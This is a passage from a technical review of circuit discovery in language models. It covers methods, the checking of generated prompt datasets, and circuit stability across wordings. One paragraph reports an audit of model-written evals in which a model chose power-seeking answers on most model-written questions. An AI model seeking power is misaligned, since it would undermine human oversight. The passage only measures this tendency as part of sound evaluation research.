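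Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on IOI and greater-than templates in GPT-2 small. On IOI, IBCircuit was better than the other methods at finding the components that earlier studies had found by hand, but on greater-than it was worse than ACDC. They still used corrupted prompts to test the circuits, so someone with only clean prompts would need a different test.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T). The method splits an activation into a relevant part and a remainder, then calculates how much of the relevant part reaches each later component. It runs in seconds and can find heads at particular token positions. However, the relevant part is often the activation's deviation from an average over a set of prompts, so the method still needs a reference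 dataset. If the averages are computed separately for each position, the prompts in that dataset have to be aligned.

Seth and colleagues compared both methods with EAP-IG on IOI templates in GPT-2 small. The table gives the share of behaviour that each circuit kept when corrupted activations or zeros replaced everything outside it. The last column shows how many of 15 well-established IOI heads were among the highest-ranked components.

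| Method | Corrupted prompts in the search | Corrupted activations outside | Zeros outside | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Yes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| IBCircuit | No | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | No | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T preserved the behaviour well, but 12 of its 15 highest-ranked components were MLP blocks, and the other three were attention heads outside the known circuit. Hsu and colleagues had reported that CD-T very accurately recovers the heads in circuits found by hand, but they ranked only attention heads, which may explain some of the disagreement.

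Removing the corrupted prompt also changes the target of the search. On IOI prompts, comparing the original and corrupted versions isolates the choice between two names. Bian and colleagues instead train IBCircuit to preserve the model's whole output, so it may keep components that only help predict that some name comes next. Its circuit may therefore differ from an EAP-IG circuit even if both methods work perfectly.

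On the request data, IBCircuit could use all 334 clean prompts. Its circuit gave the right answer an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model, but it kept 70% of the neurons. Seth and colleagues didn't check whether this circuit used the same parts of the model as the EAP-IG circuit from the 265 matched pairs, so the effect of discarding the other 69 prompts is unknown.

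### Separate circuits for each prompt or length

Researchers can also find a circuit for each prompt separately, as Wu and Barez did for individual exam questions. The prompts in the dataset then don't need to be aligned with each other, but if the method uses corrupted prompts, each one must still be aligned with its original. To compare whether two circuits use the same head for the same purpose, researchers also have to decide which tokens in the two prompts correspond.

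Grouping prompts by length is a compromise. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B using sums generated by a program. Sun divided the sums into 64 groups by how many digits each of the two numbers had, from one to eight, and scored the edges separately for each group. The clean and corrupted prompts always came from the same group.

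Sun then measured the correlation between the groups' edge rankings. At a cutoff of 0.6, the groups formed about five clusters, including one for numbers of equal length and others for sums in which the first or second number was longer. At a cutoff of 0.4, they formed a single cluster, so the circuits had something in common. But swapping the lengths of the first and second numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An average over all 64 groups would have hidden these differences.

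Longer numbers also make addition harder, so Sun's result doesn't imply that an extra clause in a story changes the circuit. Stories of equal length can have quite different structures, so it would make more sense to group generated prompts by sentence pattern and compare the groups' circuits before averaging their scores.

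## How are generated prompts checked and filtered?

When a program fills a template, the right answer follows from which word went into which slot, but generated prompts come with no such guarantee. The generator may stop mid-sentence, repeat an earlier item, label a wrong answer as right, or change more of the corrupted prompt than the researcher asked for. It makes sense to run quick automated checks first, then have people read a sample of the prompts that pass.

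| Step | What it catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format and duplicates | Empty, cut-off and repeated items | Rewordings of an earlier item |
| 2. Label | Wrong or ambiguous answers | Errors that the generator and the checker share |
| 3. Difference within the pair | Identical prompts and extra edits | Side effects of an edit on the meaning |
| 4. Tokens | Unequal lengths, answers of several tokens | Prompts of equal length whose words don't line up |
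| 5. Studied model's accuracy | Tasks the model can't do | Right answers that the model reaches by a shortcut |
| 6. Surface features | Length or wording that predicts the label | Any cue outside the chosen features |
| 7. Human audit | Faults that nobody wrote a check for | Rare faults |

Filtering may leave few usable pairs. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 pairs and 900 (90%) pass the format check. Of those, 630 (70%) have the right label, and 378 of these (60%) differ only as intended. Half of the 378, or 189, meet the token rules and get a right answer from the studied model. At that rate, a researcher who wants 1,000 usable pairs would have to generate about 5,300. Each percentage applies only to the pairs that reached that step, so a different order of checks would change the percentages but not the final 189.

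### Broken and repeated items

A fault in the text can produce a convincing but false result, as it did in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026). Ballı had a DeepSeek model write wrong answers in Turkish, paired them with right ones, and asked three models, including DeepSeek, which answer was faithful to a text. A limit of five output tokens, meant for the judges' one-letter replies, also applied to DeepSeek's writing and cut its wrong answers to a few words. One judge, GLM, then picked the right answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an existing English benchmark.

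This 32-point gap held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and an experiment with a different writer seemed to confirm it. The gap disappeared once Ballı corrected the limit. More data couldn't reveal the fault because the new items had it too. Ballı found the fault by reading the raw text. He now recommends reading 15 to 20 items per condition before calculating anything, and reporting how long the items are. A program can flag very short answers, but it can't always tell a cut-off answer from a brief one.

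Duplicates are hard to find unless they match exactly. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write pairs of true and false statements about common misconceptions. They started with 240 pairs, not counting two batches they discarded while revising their instructions. A program checked the style and passed 179, a second language model accepted 161 of those, and 135 remained after a program removed repeated questions. The researchers then read all 135 and found four more near-duplicates, which left 131, or 55% of the original pairs.

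### Wrong labels

For their first batch, Namjoo and colleagues asked the generator for false statements that open with a negation. The generator sometimes negated the misconception, which made the statement true. If the misconception is that bats are blind, for example, "No, bats are not blind" cannot be the false half of a pair. They rewrote the instructions to include good and bad examples, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 check that each false statement asserts the misconception.

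Using one language model to check another works best if they make different mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, a judge that normally detects 90% of such errors would miss 5. But if 30 of the 50 come from a misconception that both models learned, the judge misses all 30 and detects 18 of the other 20, so 32 errors remain. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), which tests automatic measures of text quality on generated data, describes shared architecture and training data as a concern that is critical mainly when the generator and judge are the same model. Using a judge from another company avoids that overlap, but both models may still have learned the same misconception from the web.

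Judges can also miss differences that greatly affect how well the tested models perform. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used GPT-4o to write answers with planted errors, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new versions of 200 of them from the same instructions. GPT-4o rated the errors in both sets as equally subtle, but all seven tested models did worse on Claude's versions, by an average of 17.8 points. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. In a circuit study, such a change in difficulty could mean that the studied model does the task on one generator's prompts but fails on another's.

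In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic released about 24,500 multiple-choice questions that test models for tendencies such as seeking power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. A 2024 audit, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, found wrong answer keys, hints in the answers and missing options. It also found faults in some of the human-written questions.

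The two kinds of question also got very different responses. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions in that category and 88% of the model-written ones. GPT-4o-mini, a judge model from another company, rated the model-written questions higher for quality on average, 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2, so its scores did not reveal the gap in responses. When a newer model wrote questions on the same topics as the human-written ones, the average gap in responses shrank to 2 or 3 percentage points.

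The same audit introduced a test for unclear questions, in which researchers give a model the definition of power-seeking and ask it for the most and then the least power-seeking answer to each question. If the model can't give both, the question may be confusing or mislabelled, or so extreme that the model always refuses. Researchers could test generated sycophancy prompts the same way before looking for a circuit.

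A program can sometimes replace a judge. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, generated logic problems with a program and discarded every problem whose question didn't follow from the given facts and rules. A program can't check a generated story this way unless the researcher fixes the facts first and uses the generator only to put them into words. Even then, somebody has to check that the facts are unchanged in the story.

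### Comparing the pair and counting tokens

If a program made the corrupted prompt, comparing its text with the original shows whether the edit happened. Ballı tested this on 50 sentences in which a program was meant to replace the first number. By design, the program left 20 of them unchanged, and the comparison found all 20 without anyone having to read the sentences.

When the generator wrote both prompts, a program can count the tokens that differ and reject pairs with unexpected changes, but it can't tell whether a permitted change has altered the meaning of the rest. Namjoo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether each false statement still made the same claim after the generator had restyled it. The model flagged 40 of the 111 pairs from the revised instructions. The researchers kept the flagged pairs because they needed only the true and false labels to be right. In a circuit study, a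 change in both claim and style would be a confound, so flagged pairs would need closer attention.

The CircuitKIT toolkit combines several checks and grades a dataset before the search begins. Seth and colleagues refer to eight core checks but name only seven, and they give no numerical thresholds:

- The clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens.
- The answer is a single token.
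- The studied model is right often enough.
- The logit difference gives a usable signal.
- The answers are balanced between classes.
- No pair occurs twice.
- The corruption method changes or preserves length as it is supposed to.

Other checks depend on the type of dataset. Each dataset is rated green if it passed, yellow if the circuit search may be noisy, or red if it is unsuitable. The rating applies only to the model being studied, because another model may split words into tokens differently or do worse at the task.

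These checks mainly show that a search can run. A dataset with 5% of its labels wrong could still pass, because a model can be right "often enough" despite a few bad items. When CircuitKIT makes the corrupted prompts, users can also check whether the label changed as intended and use embeddings to measure how much the meaning changed. Seth and colleagues warn that their automatic edits may leave safety-related requests unchanged, and recommend that users supply the corrupted prompts for these.

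### Guessing the label from surface features

Even if every label is right, the wording may reveal the answer. Namjoo and colleagues tested for this in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, each paired with one true and one false answer. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length, and how varied they are. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these features, without the questions, which answers were true.

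They measured the classifier's success by the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On TruthfulQA, the AUC was 0.715, and the classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly. They kept the two answers to each question together when splitting the data, so the classifier couldn't be trained on one and tested on the other.

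Most of the signal came from negation. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, and the AUC fell to 0.592 without the two negation features. True answers to questions about misconceptions often have to deny something, so negation is partly a legitimate sign of truth, but a model could also use it without knowing the facts.

The problem isn't limited to generated text, since people wrote the answers in TruthfulQA, but the two worst results in the study came from datasets with model-written wrong answers. In HaluEval QA the AUC was 0.973, because the wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. In the medical dataset MedHallu it was 0.821, and length explained only part of that result. At the other end, the AUC was 0.509 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

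In a circuit study, researchers can train the same kind of classifier to tell clean prompts from corrupted ones using features unrelated to the task, such as length and negation. If a program only swapped two names, these features are the same in both prompts and the AUC should be 0.5. If a generator wrote both prompts and the AUC is 0.8, the pairs differ systematically in a way that could distort the attribution scores. This check would have been useful in Saadatinia and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, where a classifier could have separated the target prompts from web text by their answer options alone.

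A low AUC rules out only the features in the classifier, not differences in tone, topic or the order of events. Namjoo and colleagues note that looking at the answers alone misses cues that depend on the question. Adding features detects more problems, but with a few hundred pairs, a large classifier may also find patterns that arose by chance.

### Reading a random sample

A human audit estimates how many faults remain after all the automatic checks. Suppose two people read 200 randomly chosen pairs and find 6 with errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, but the sample is small. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

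$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.03$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true rate in a large dataset could be about half or twice the estimate.

Reading 20 items, as Ballı suggests, will almost certainly expose a fault that affects most of the dataset, such as the cut-off answers. But if 14% of the items were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time.

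The sample should come from the final dataset, because the error rate before filtering is a poor guide to the rate afterward. It should also include enough items from each condition. If all the errors are in one of ten topics, a sample of 200 contains only about 20 items from that topic. The readers need the same written definition of an error, or they may disagree about whether a slightly warmer corrupted prompt counts as one.

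### What filtering removes

Filtering also changes which prompts represent the task. Suppose a generated dataset is half single sentences and half short stories. If 80% of the sentences pass the length rule but only 20% of the stories do, stories fall from half of the dataset to a fifth. The average attribution scores, and the circuit, will then mostly reflect the sentences.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used program-made prompts to compare circuits for words of different frequency. For subject-verb agreement, the prompts required noun pairs of matching length. No pairs among the rarest nouns qualified, and the most common nouns couldn't be matched either, so the comparison covered only the three middle frequency bands.

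Removing surface cues can also make a dataset's topics much less balanced. Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the TruthfulQA pair that most reinforced the classifier's cues, then put pairs back where they could. This made the wording more balanced, lowering the AUC to 0.528, and left 476 of the 790 pairs. Only one of ten politics questions and three of 16 nutrition questions remained, compared with 12 of 13 about advertising.

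Training on the filtered pairs did help, however. The researchers trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, then tested them on the 131 generated pairs, whose false statements are written in the style of TruthfulQA's true answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 27% after training on all of TruthfulQA and 45% after training on the filtered pairs. The first classifier had learned the style so thoroughly that it did much worse than guessing when the style was reversed. Four of the nine models showed no statistically significant change.

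Keeping only prompts that the studied model gets right also makes it harder to compare models. On the program-written logic problems of Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the reasoning steps right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 50%. If researchers filtered such problems separately for each model, the two models would have different sets, and any difference between their circuits could come from the problems. Keeping only the problems that both models solve would give them the same set, but the problems in it would be easier.

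Together, these filters can remove the variety that a generator was meant to provide. Short prompts of matching length, with one-token answers that the model always gets right, are much like template output. They probably contain more varied words, but the filters have removed the long sentences, unusual constructions and difficult cases.

### The model's mistakes

Discarding wrong answers would matter less if a circuit that explains a model's successes also explained its failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. The data came from templates, code documentation written by a program, and school science exams, and included no prompts written by a language model.

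For indirect object identification, they ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 template prompts and found 884 on which it scored the wrong name above the correct one. They then tested four circuits on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 of the remaining ones, counting how often each circuit chose the same name as the full model. In each test, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with average activations from prompts with three different names. One of the circuits came from Edge Pruning, which learns through training which edges to remove.

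| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-found circuit disagreed with GPT-2 small on about 85% of the prompts the model got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct name on those prompts. These disagreements hardly affected its average faithfulness of 0.96, because GPT-2 small got less than 1% of the prompts wrong.

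The shortage of errors in the data used to find the circuits explains only part of the result. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC on 500 prompts the model answered correctly and 500 it answered incorrectly, the circuit matched 44.2% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.4%. On difficult science questions, where Gemma-2 2B was wrong 38% of the time, a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its incorrect ones.

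The model makes some errors by such a small margin that any small disturbance could reverse them, so the researchers compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. On the same science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the gap disappeared, with 46.7% agreement on right answers and 54.9% on wrong ones. On the name task, it remained for every circuit. In a small model that completes code documentation, however, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers.

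Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found circuit was missing. They restored attention-head outputs at 63 combinations of head and position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 errors. The larger circuit matched 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same kind typically matched 29% of the errors.

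Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given. In one experiment, the researchers replaced what the restored heads had read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This brought back the right name on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. The object should not affect who receives it, and in the templates a program chooses it at random. It still affects the model's choice, and researchers who had discarded the wrong answers would have had little chance of noticing this.

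The model probably makes more errors on generated prompts than on these templates, because generated prompts vary more, so keeping only the prompts it answers correctly would hide more of its behaviour. Researchers could still use only those prompts to find a circuit and keep the rest as a second test. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly, before testing any circuit, and reporting the circuit's agreement with the model separately for each group. When the model is wrong, the circuit counts as matching it only if it gives the same wrong answer.

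### What to publish

Other researchers can rebuild a template dataset from its frames, word lists and random seed. To assess a generated one, they need the prompts themselves and a record of how they came about:

- **The generator.** This means its exact version, the date and the sampling settings. A general name such as "deepseek-chat" can refer to a different model a few months later, and the 17.8-point change in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* came from changing only the generator.
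- **The instructions.** These include any examples, earlier drafts that produced some of the data, and the number of items per request.
- **The pass rates.** A paper should give the number of items before and after every check, in order, with the thresholds and the version of any model that acted as judge.
- **The rejected items.** With these, others can see whether a filter removed a particular sentence pattern or topic.
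- **The audit.** Readers need the sample size, the definition of an error, the number found and the interval around the estimated rate.
- **The studied model's accuracy.** The figure should come from before the researchers removed any wrong answers.

The number of items generated per request can change the data. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, had language models answer a survey as 2,000 different people. Asking for ten people at a time instead of one increased the error in the correlations between answers by 48–58% for one model and 114–127% for another, because each set of answers influenced the next. However, the 2024 audit of model-written questions recommends batches of 40 because they contain fewer duplicates. A circuit study could face the same trade-off, since a generator with its earlier prompts in context may avoid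 repeating their topics but copy their structure.

Namjoo and colleagues come close to this standard. They published the model versions, sampling settings, full instructions, raw output, counts at each step and a record of their checks against written sources. By contrast, nobody can tell whether the 332 sycophancy situations missing from Jain and colleagues' data were duplicates, were failures or were never written.

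## Does the circuit change when the wording changes?

A generated dataset that passes every check usually still contains more wordings of the task than a handful of templates. This affects a circuit study only if the circuit depends on the wording. Researchers have tested whether it does in four recent studies, mostly with sentences that people wrote.

### Name order in one model, wording in another

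*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). The prompts came from 15 hand-written frames, each in two name orders, with 100 prompts per combination. Some frames differ very little. For example, the two people "were working at" a place in one frame and "were commuting to" it in another.

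They then found a separate circuit for every prompt that the model got right, using a method called ACC++ (short for attention causal communication). ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt and no activation patching. It works backward from the answer:

1. Find the components that directly affect the right answer's logit.
2. For each attention head among them, note which two tokens it connects, such as the final "to" and "Mary".
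3. List the signals that could make the head connect them. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one of the directions to which the head responds. In GPT-2 small, each head has 64 pairs of these directions.
4. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the head's attention, and remove the largest ones until the attention falls below a threshold.
5. Add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, and repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

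Each edge therefore records which component influences which head, and along which direction. The method doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to send a signal. Franco and colleagues set the threshold by a rule of thumb.

To compare two prompts, they calculated the Jaccard index of their circuits, counting an edge as shared only if its direction also matched. They then grouped the most similar circuits. The comparison doesn't use token positions, so the circuits for the two name orders can't differ merely because the names are in different places.

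In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and the 15 frames made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the frames, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits for the two name orders tended to separate, but several groups contained both name orders and different wordings.

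It is therefore hard to know in advance which changes to a prompt are minor. A researcher who varied only the frames would conclude that the IOI circuit is stable in GPT-2 small and unstable in Pythia-160M.

Franco and colleagues also compared the most typical circuit from each of the two groups in GPT-2 small. Both circuits contain the same name mover head, but very different signals direct it to the right name. When the recipient comes second, four heads mark the name with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responds to that feature. When the recipient comes first, this can't work, and the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

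In Pythia-160M, the typical circuits for "working at" and "commuting to" belong to different groups but mostly use the same heads in the same way. In all three models, the groups became less distinct when the comparison included only heads and MLP blocks, without edges or directions. This is consistent with Nainani and colleagues, who found the same 26 heads but some new edges when they repeated the recipient's name.

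Name order affected the circuits even more than language did. Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and used them to trace circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by template structure and then by language, although translation replaces nearly every word.

A dataset that mixes both name orders can hide this difference. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed important for IOI when tested on all prompts together. Its activations showed that it was involved only when the subject came first.

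### Two groups of agreement sentences

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also reports circuits for single prompts, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The prompts come from hand-written templates for three tasks: 15 sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement, each in a singular and a plural version; seven IOI frames in two name orders; and one frame for greater-than.

The researchers scored edges with a variant of EAP-IG called conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change in each step from the corrupted input to the clean one by the gradient at that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation moves by 3 while the gradient is 0, and then by 1 while the gradient is 2. The output changes by 2, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by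 the average gradient of 1 and gives 4. When the researchers drew new samples from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

The overlap within groups matters because scores from a single prompt are noisy. Méloux and colleagues measured this noise on greater-than prompts in GPT-2 small. When they removed edges one at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If this noise explained the low overlap between the two groups, circuits within a group should overlap just as little.

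One pair of prompts shows what can go wrong when researchers use a circuit from one template on another. The prompts are "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", the second of which could continue with "likes". The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, for a Jaccard index of 0.126. Random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.011. The table gives the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

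| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like … | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the teachers prompt preserved most of the behaviour on the senators prompt, but the circuit from the senators prompt favoured the wrong verb forms on the teachers prompt. The researchers chose this pair to show that such a reversal can happen, so the result isn't evidence of how often reversals occur.

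The templates also differ in grammar. In six of the 15 agreement patterns, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, like "parent", so its number is already available where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, the noun comes earlier, like "senators", and attention heads have to move that information to the last position. If the two groups of circuits follow this division, they differ because of grammar, which a simple paraphrase might leave unchanged.

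The researchers argue that because people can express a task in countless templates, finding a complete circuit for it may be "an unattainable goal", and changing a model's behaviour through a known circuit may fail on new wordings. But many templates could share a circuit. The 30 agreement templates produced only two clearly separated groups in GPT-2 small. If most new templates fell into one of these groups, two circuits might cover most of the task. Adding templates and counting how often a new group appears would test the claim more directly.

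The evidence from the other two tasks is also weaker. Greater-than has only one template, so it can't be used to compare templates. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the researchers used circuits of 6,000 edges, about 18% of the model. Even at that size, the average faithfulness error on single prompts was above their limit of 0.2.

They also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, use one circuit for all templates. On a task of closing a quotation mark in Python code, the circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary model. On a second coding task, the average was 0.39 in both, so sparsity did not make the templates share one circuit.

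### Does a circuit work on other versions of the task?

Two circuits can share few edges and still work on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore tested transfer by finding a circuit on one version of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (keeping track of which object is in which box). The variants differ in complexity (e.g. two or three people in an IOI prompt), syntax (e.g. active or passive sentences), or subject matter (e.g. names or single letters). They disclose using AI for coding and editing but not for writing prompts, so the wording is presumably their own.

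For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They tested every circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from related ones. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit did worse than the test variant's own circuit by more than the noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table combines the results from the three models.

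| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs, but about three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so this overall result mostly reflects that task. Every circuit transferred on sequence completion, while on IOI both circuits transferred in only three of 21 pairs.

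Some of the entity-binding variants don't change the wording. Each prompt lists several objects and their boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. Eight of the variants differ only in which object in the list the question is about, from the first to the eighth. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

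This large drop is evidence that circuits depend on position, but it isn't evidence about paraphrasing. It still matters for generated data because a generator might mostly produce questions about the last object in a list. The circuit would then mostly reflect that position, even if every prompt used different words.

In most pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred. For example, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit from the shorter sums didn't work on the longer ones. The longer sums may require everything the shorter ones do and more.

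Edge overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap index was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. These results don't show whether circuits with different edges compute different things.

### Paraphrases, new datasets and resampling

Méloux and colleagues tested paraphrasing directly, running EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They varied the data in three separate ways. They replaced the prompts with paraphrases, generated new datasets with the same program, and used bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats.

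The original prompts came from templates. Méloux and colleagues describe the new ones as paraphrased versions but don't say whether a person, a program or a language model reworded them.

The average edge overlap between circuits was 0.80 with paraphrases, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.56 with bootstrap resampling. The paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase its prompts, which consist of "The" and a noun. For that task, the circuit found in GPT-2 small was identical on every new dataset and bootstrap sample, which raises the other two averages.

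The table compares the five combinations of model and task that had all three tests.

| Task and model | Paraphrases | New datasets | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
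| Average | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

On IOI, paraphrasing changed the circuit about as much as generating a new dataset did, with differences of at most 0.02. On greater-than, paraphrases gave less overlap than new datasets in one model and much more in the other. There is no consistent sign that paraphrasing changed the circuits more than generating a new dataset did.

The bootstrap results are surprisingly low, because resampling a representative dataset should change the circuit about as much as generating new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues attribute the result to noisy edge scores, which make the average depend heavily on which prompts are in the sample. But the same noise should affect new datasets too.

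On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new datasets and 16% for paraphrases. Part of this gap may come from the source of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues used both an existing IOI dataset and a program that generates IOI prompts, and the bootstrap samples may have come from the dataset while the others came from the program. The new datasets are therefore probably a better noise floor for the paraphrases.

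Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small exceeded 0.8.

### Why the results seem to conflict

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* cites Méloux and colleagues as observing that paraphrasing can produce "dramatically different circuits". An average overlap of 0.80 doesn't fit that description, but the citation is to a 2025 version of their paper and the figures above come from a 2026 version, so the results may have changed. Even with the newer figures, the two studies can both be right.

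The main difference is that Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, while *Demystifying Variance* compared single prompts. Suppose a task has two frames, A and B. Ten edges matter only for frame A, with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, down to 0.1. Ten other edges matter only for frame B and have the same ten scores. A ten-edge circuit found on frame A shares no edges with one found on frame B.

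Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of both frames. Averaging halves every score, and the top ten edges are the five strongest from each frame. Any other dataset with the same balance gives the same ten edges, so the overlap between datasets is 1 even though the overlap between frames is 0. If the paraphrased datasets contained similar mixtures of wordings, their circuits could be very similar for the same reason.

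The circuits also differed greatly in size. With one common setting of EAP-IG, Méloux and colleagues' circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between seven and 25 edges, while the two agreement circuits above had more than 700 each. A very small circuit may contain only the edges used on nearly every prompt, and templates may differ mainly in the weaker edges. A single edge also changes the index more when circuits are small. If two seven-edge circuits share six edges, the index is 6/8, or 0.75.

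The near-zero overlap came from the agreement task, the only one that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. The templates for that task change the grammar, whereas a paraphrase of an IOI prompt could keep the order and repetition of the names.

### What to expect from generated prompts

None of the four studies compares circuits found with hand-written prompts to circuits found with prompts that a language model wrote. Their results still suggest what might happen when a dataset mixes many frames.

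This probably makes a circuit look stable even if the model handles the frames differently. In the example with frames A and B, drawing more prompts in the same proportions would never reveal the two circuits. High overlap between circuits found on different samples from one generator is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one circuit for the whole task.

The proportions of the frames also affect the circuit. If 80% of the prompts use frame A, eight of the top ten edges come from frame A and two from frame B. This circuit shares seven edges with the one from the balanced dataset, for an index of 7/13, or 0.54. Two generators that use the same frames in different proportions could thus lead to quite different circuits.

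A program can put the recipient first in exactly half of the IOI prompts, but a language model writing the prompts might do so in 80% of them. The circuit found in GPT-2 small would then mostly reflect that order. Counting the name orders and balancing them would solve this problem in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia-160M balancing the wording would matter more.

Researchers who don't know which feature to balance could group the prompts by how the model processes them. ACC++ needs no corrupted prompts, and Franco and colleagues' comparison ignores token positions, so this could work for generated prompts of any length.

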